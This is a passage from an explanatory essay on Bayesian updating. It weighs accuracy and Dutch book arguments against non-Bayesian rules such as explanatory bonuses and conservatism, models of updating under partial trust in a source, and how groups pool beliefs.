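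R. A. Briggs and Richard Pettigrew later found an argument that doesn't rely on the agent's own probabilities. They proved that if an agent's rule isn't Bayesian for its prior, some other prior paired with a Bayesian rule has greater total accuracy in every possible case. Suppose an agent believes that a signal will be right 70% of the time but moves only to 60% when it arrives. The squared errors of these two beliefs add up to 0.25 if the signal is right and 0.85 if it is wrong. If both beliefs were 65%, the totals would be 0.245 and 0.845, both lower.

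But the improved agent has also changed its opinion of the signal. As Pettigrew acknowledges, the argument rules out only the combination of the first agent's prior and rule. The agent could fix the mismatch by trusting the signal less instead of reacting to it more.

### Is a faster rule worth the cost?

Douven (2020), in *The Ecological Rationality of Explanatory Reasoning*, accepts that a bookie can exploit non-Bayesian agents but denies that this makes them irrational. People who eat in restaurants also predictably lose money, but they think the meal is worth the price. On this view, whether it is irrational to use a non-Bayesian rule depends on whether the rule offers something in return for the losses.

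The main advantage he proposes is that agents usually become confident of the truth sooner under the rule that gives a bonus to the best explanation. If a coin always lands heads and there are eleven possible biases, a Bayesian needs about 23 tosses to become 90% sure of the right one, while an agent using a bonus of 0.05 needs about 14.

Pettigrew replies that this measure of speed also rewards terrible rules. An agent could wait for ten draws from an urn of ten balls, become certain that the urn has exactly the proportions it has seen, and never change its mind. If it ever finds the truth, it does so on the tenth draw, which makes it faster than either rule by Douven's measure.

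Douven's simulation of an intensive care unit takes errors into account too. Each patient has an unknown condition with eleven possible values, and a new test result arrives in every time step while the risk of death rises. Doctors treat a patient as soon as they are 90% sure of one value. The right treatment lowers the risk of death, and the wrong one raises it. At the start, a quarter of the 200 doctors used Bayes' rule, and the rest used one of three rules that favour good explanations. After each doctor had treated 100 patients, the more successful half stayed and were copied. After 100 generations, no Bayesians remained in any of the 100 runs. The most common survivors used the bonus rule, with a bonus of only about 0.01.

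The contest was unfair to the Bayesians, because selection could adjust the bonus but not the 90% threshold. A bonus makes doctors act sooner, as would a lower threshold. The Bayesian doctors had the right model, so if they had also timed each treatment to maximise the patient's expected chance of survival, no other rule could have saved more patients on average. Pettigrew raises a similar objection to a game of Douven's in which players must declare a hypothesis whenever they are 90% sure of it. He also cites P. M. Brown's 1976 proof that if agents choose whatever act has the highest expected utility, they expect to choose at least as well after conditioning as after any other update.

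Douven's result still matters for doctors who use a fixed threshold, and he cites evidence that real doctors decide in roughly this way. It supports correcting one simple habit with another, but it gives an ideal Bayesian no reason to depart from Bayes' rule.

Douven also objects that we want beliefs that are actually accurate, and expected accuracy doesn't guarantee that. Pettigrew compares this to choosing a painkiller. We pick the one we expect to work best because we care about the actual pain and can't know in advance which pill will relieve it. He argues that if we know something our prior leaves out, we should add it to the prior and then condition.

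### Putting the doubt into the model

Following this advice, the agent with the coin would add 0.5 to its list of candidates, or add every chance between 0 and 1. A Bayesian with the longer list would find that the coin is fair and, unlike the conservative agent, would know that it had found the right answer. But the agent must think of the right alternatives in advance, and a longer list takes more evidence and more computation to work through.

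A more general doubt concerns the source of the evidence. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, study an agent that has a description of how a source produces signals but believes the description with only some probability τ. For each hypothesis θ, the agent takes the probability of signal s to be

τ × σ(s | θ) + (1 − τ) × ρ(s | θ),

where σ is the description and ρ is whatever process the agent suspects instead. It then applies Bayes' rule.

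In their example, Max receives a text message asking for money. Relatives and acquaintances are both twice as likely to send a genuine request if they need help, but acquaintances almost never ask, while scammers always do. The table shows how strongly Max should believe that the sender needs help if he starts at 50%.

| Sender | Chance of a genuine request if help is needed | If it isn't needed | Max's belief with full trust | With 99% trust |
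|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | 67% | 33% | 67% | 66% |
| Acquaintance | 0.02% | 0.01% | 67% | 50.2% |

With full trust, only the two-to-one ratio matters, so both messages have the same effect. But if Max starts with 99% trust, the acquaintance's message has almost no effect, because it is far more likely to be a scam and Max's trust in it falls to about 1.5%.

Noor and Yang show that this dependence on rarity distinguishes distrust from other departures from Bayes' rule. In the best-known non-Bayesian models, agents respond only to the ratio. An agent that also responds to rarity but otherwise satisfies the axioms of Bayesian updating behaves exactly like a Bayesian with limited trust. Noor and Yang also cite an experiment by Hu in which 95% of subjects behaved as if they didn't fully trust what they had been told about their evidence.

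If an agent suspects that a signal came from a process that reveals nothing about the state, its new belief is a weighted average of its old belief and the posterior it would have if it fully trusted the signal. For a single signal, this is conservative updating, and the weight on the full-trust posterior shrinks as the signal becomes more surprising. Conservatism, which psychologists have documented as a bias since the 1960s, may therefore sometimes reflect a Bayesian's reasonable suspicion. But suspicion helps only if the agent suspects the right kind of error. An agent that has a signal's meaning backwards, and suspects only that the signal might be noise, will still update in the wrong direction, though less far.

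Bayesians can also accept a simple rule as a shortcut. Dellsén, in *The Heuristic Conception of Inference to the Best Explanation*, argues that looking for the best explanation is mainly a way to find the most probable hypothesis available, which an investigator can then use as a working hypothesis. On this view the rule needs no bonus for good explanations and doesn't compete with Bayes' rule. Similarly, *Variational Bayes and non-Bayesian Updating* (2024) points out that a behavioural economist would classify tempering as an error, though a statistician may use it deliberately to protect against a wrong model.

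### Who counts as a Bayesian?

Noor and Yang require a plausible account of what the agent doubts, because without one an agent's updates can easily be made to look Bayesian. Suppose an agent starts with a belief of 50%, and a signal moves it to either 20% or 90%. These updates are Bayesian under some model of the signal. According to Noor and Yang, Shmaya and Yariv showed in 2016 that such a model exists whenever the starting belief lies strictly between the possible updated beliefs.

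In later work that Noor and Yang describe, Bohren and Hauser also use the agent's forecasts of its own future beliefs. They determine when beliefs and forecasts together fit Bayesian updating on a possibly wrong model. A Bayesian's forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, must average to its present belief. To be Bayesian, the agent in the example must therefore assign a probability of 3/7 to reaching 90%. If it considers both results equally likely, its beliefs and forecasts don't fit Bayesian updating on any model.

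An observer who knows only how often each belief actually occurs can rule out much less. Noor and Yang report Molavi's 2025 result that, in this case, an agent is consistent with Bayes' rule under some model unless it comes to believe in a state it had completely excluded. Agents who average probabilities can fail even this test, since a neighbour may give some probability to a hypothesis they had given none.

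The model that makes an agent look Bayesian may be one that nobody would hold. For conservative updating with weight γ, Bervoets and colleagues replace each hypothesis's probability p_θ(x) with

(1 − γ) × (the agent's current forecast of x) + γ × p_θ(x).

If the candidates for a coin's chance of heads are 0.3 and 0.6 and the weight is 10%, an agent that considers them equally likely updates like a Bayesian comparing 0.435 with 0.465. Once the agent gives 0.6 a probability of two thirds, it updates like a Bayesian comparing 0.48 with 0.51. A Bayesian who updated the same way throughout would have to believe that the coin's chance of heads depends on the observer's opinion.

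Douven once proposed a similar construction to protect the bonus rule from Dutch books. The agent picks a new prior for which ordinary conditioning gives the same posteriors as the bonus rule. Pettigrew answers that this prior contradicts known chances. In the earlier example, with a three-ball urn and a bonus of 1, an agent that considers both colours equally likely overall has to believe that an urn with two violet balls yields violet 8/9 of the time. Switching to the new prior without any evidence also violates Bayes' rule, and a bookie could exploit the switch.

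### Does a group of Bayesians make a Bayesian group?

A committee that acts as one body needs a single belief. When a public report arrives, the committee can pool its members' opinions and then update the pooled opinion, or it can pool their opinions after each member has updated. The statistician Albert Madansky called a group externally Bayesian if the order makes no difference.

Log-linear pooling has this property if the members agree on the likelihood L(θ), which is the probability of the report under each hypothesis, and their weights w_i add up to one. Before rescaling, pooling the updated beliefs gives

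Π [p_i(θ) × L(θ)]^(w_i) = Π p_i(θ)^(w_i) × L(θ)^(Σ w_i)
= [Π p_i(θ)^(w_i)] × L(θ),

which is the pooled belief updated once.

With linear averaging, the result depends on whether people average their probabilities before or after updating. Suppose Lena gives A a probability of 80% and Max gives it 20%, and both think a favourable report has an 80% chance of appearing if A is true and a 20% chance if A is false. If they average first, they get 50%, and the report raises this to 80%. If they update first, Lena moves to 94% and Max to 50%, and the average is 72%. Log-linear pooling with equal weights gives 80% in either order.

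A bookie can exploit the difference. Before the report, the members' average probabilities imply that A has an 80% chance if the report is favourable. The bookie sells the committee a $1 bet on A for 80 cents, to be called off if the report is unfavourable. Otherwise, the bookie buys the bet back for 72 cents. With a side bet on the report, the committee loses about four cents whatever happens, even though both members follow Bayes' rule exactly.

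The committee could keep averaging if it also changed the weights. Lena put the probability of a favourable report at 68%, and Max put it at 32%. If the committee weights their updated opinions in these proportions, the average is 80%, as it should be. The committee then reasons like a Bayesian who assumes that one member has the right beliefs and uses the report to learn which.

External Bayesianity concerns evidence that everyone sees, and it can be a drawback when evidence is private. The table shows the log-linear result for Lena and Max after a favourable report. Their pooled belief beforehand is 50% with either set of weights, so one report should always raise it to 80%.

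| Who sees the report | Weights of one half each | Weights of one each |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 80% | 94% |
| Only Lena | 67% | 80% |

If the committee uses weights that add up to one, it gives Lena's private evidence only half its proper effect, but if it uses weights of one each, it counts public evidence twice. No fixed weights are right in both cases, so the committee needs to know which evidence each member saw, as it did when one report might have been a copy of another.

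The accuracy argument doesn't carry over easily to groups either. Members with different priors each expect their own conditioned beliefs to be the most accurate, so there is no common standard for the group's belief until someone decides whose expectations count. Greaves and Wallace's theorem also assumes that the rule an agent follows doesn't affect the evidence it will receive. In a group, the rule one member follows affects what the others can learn, which is how mild condescension can help the group while harming each member who practises it.
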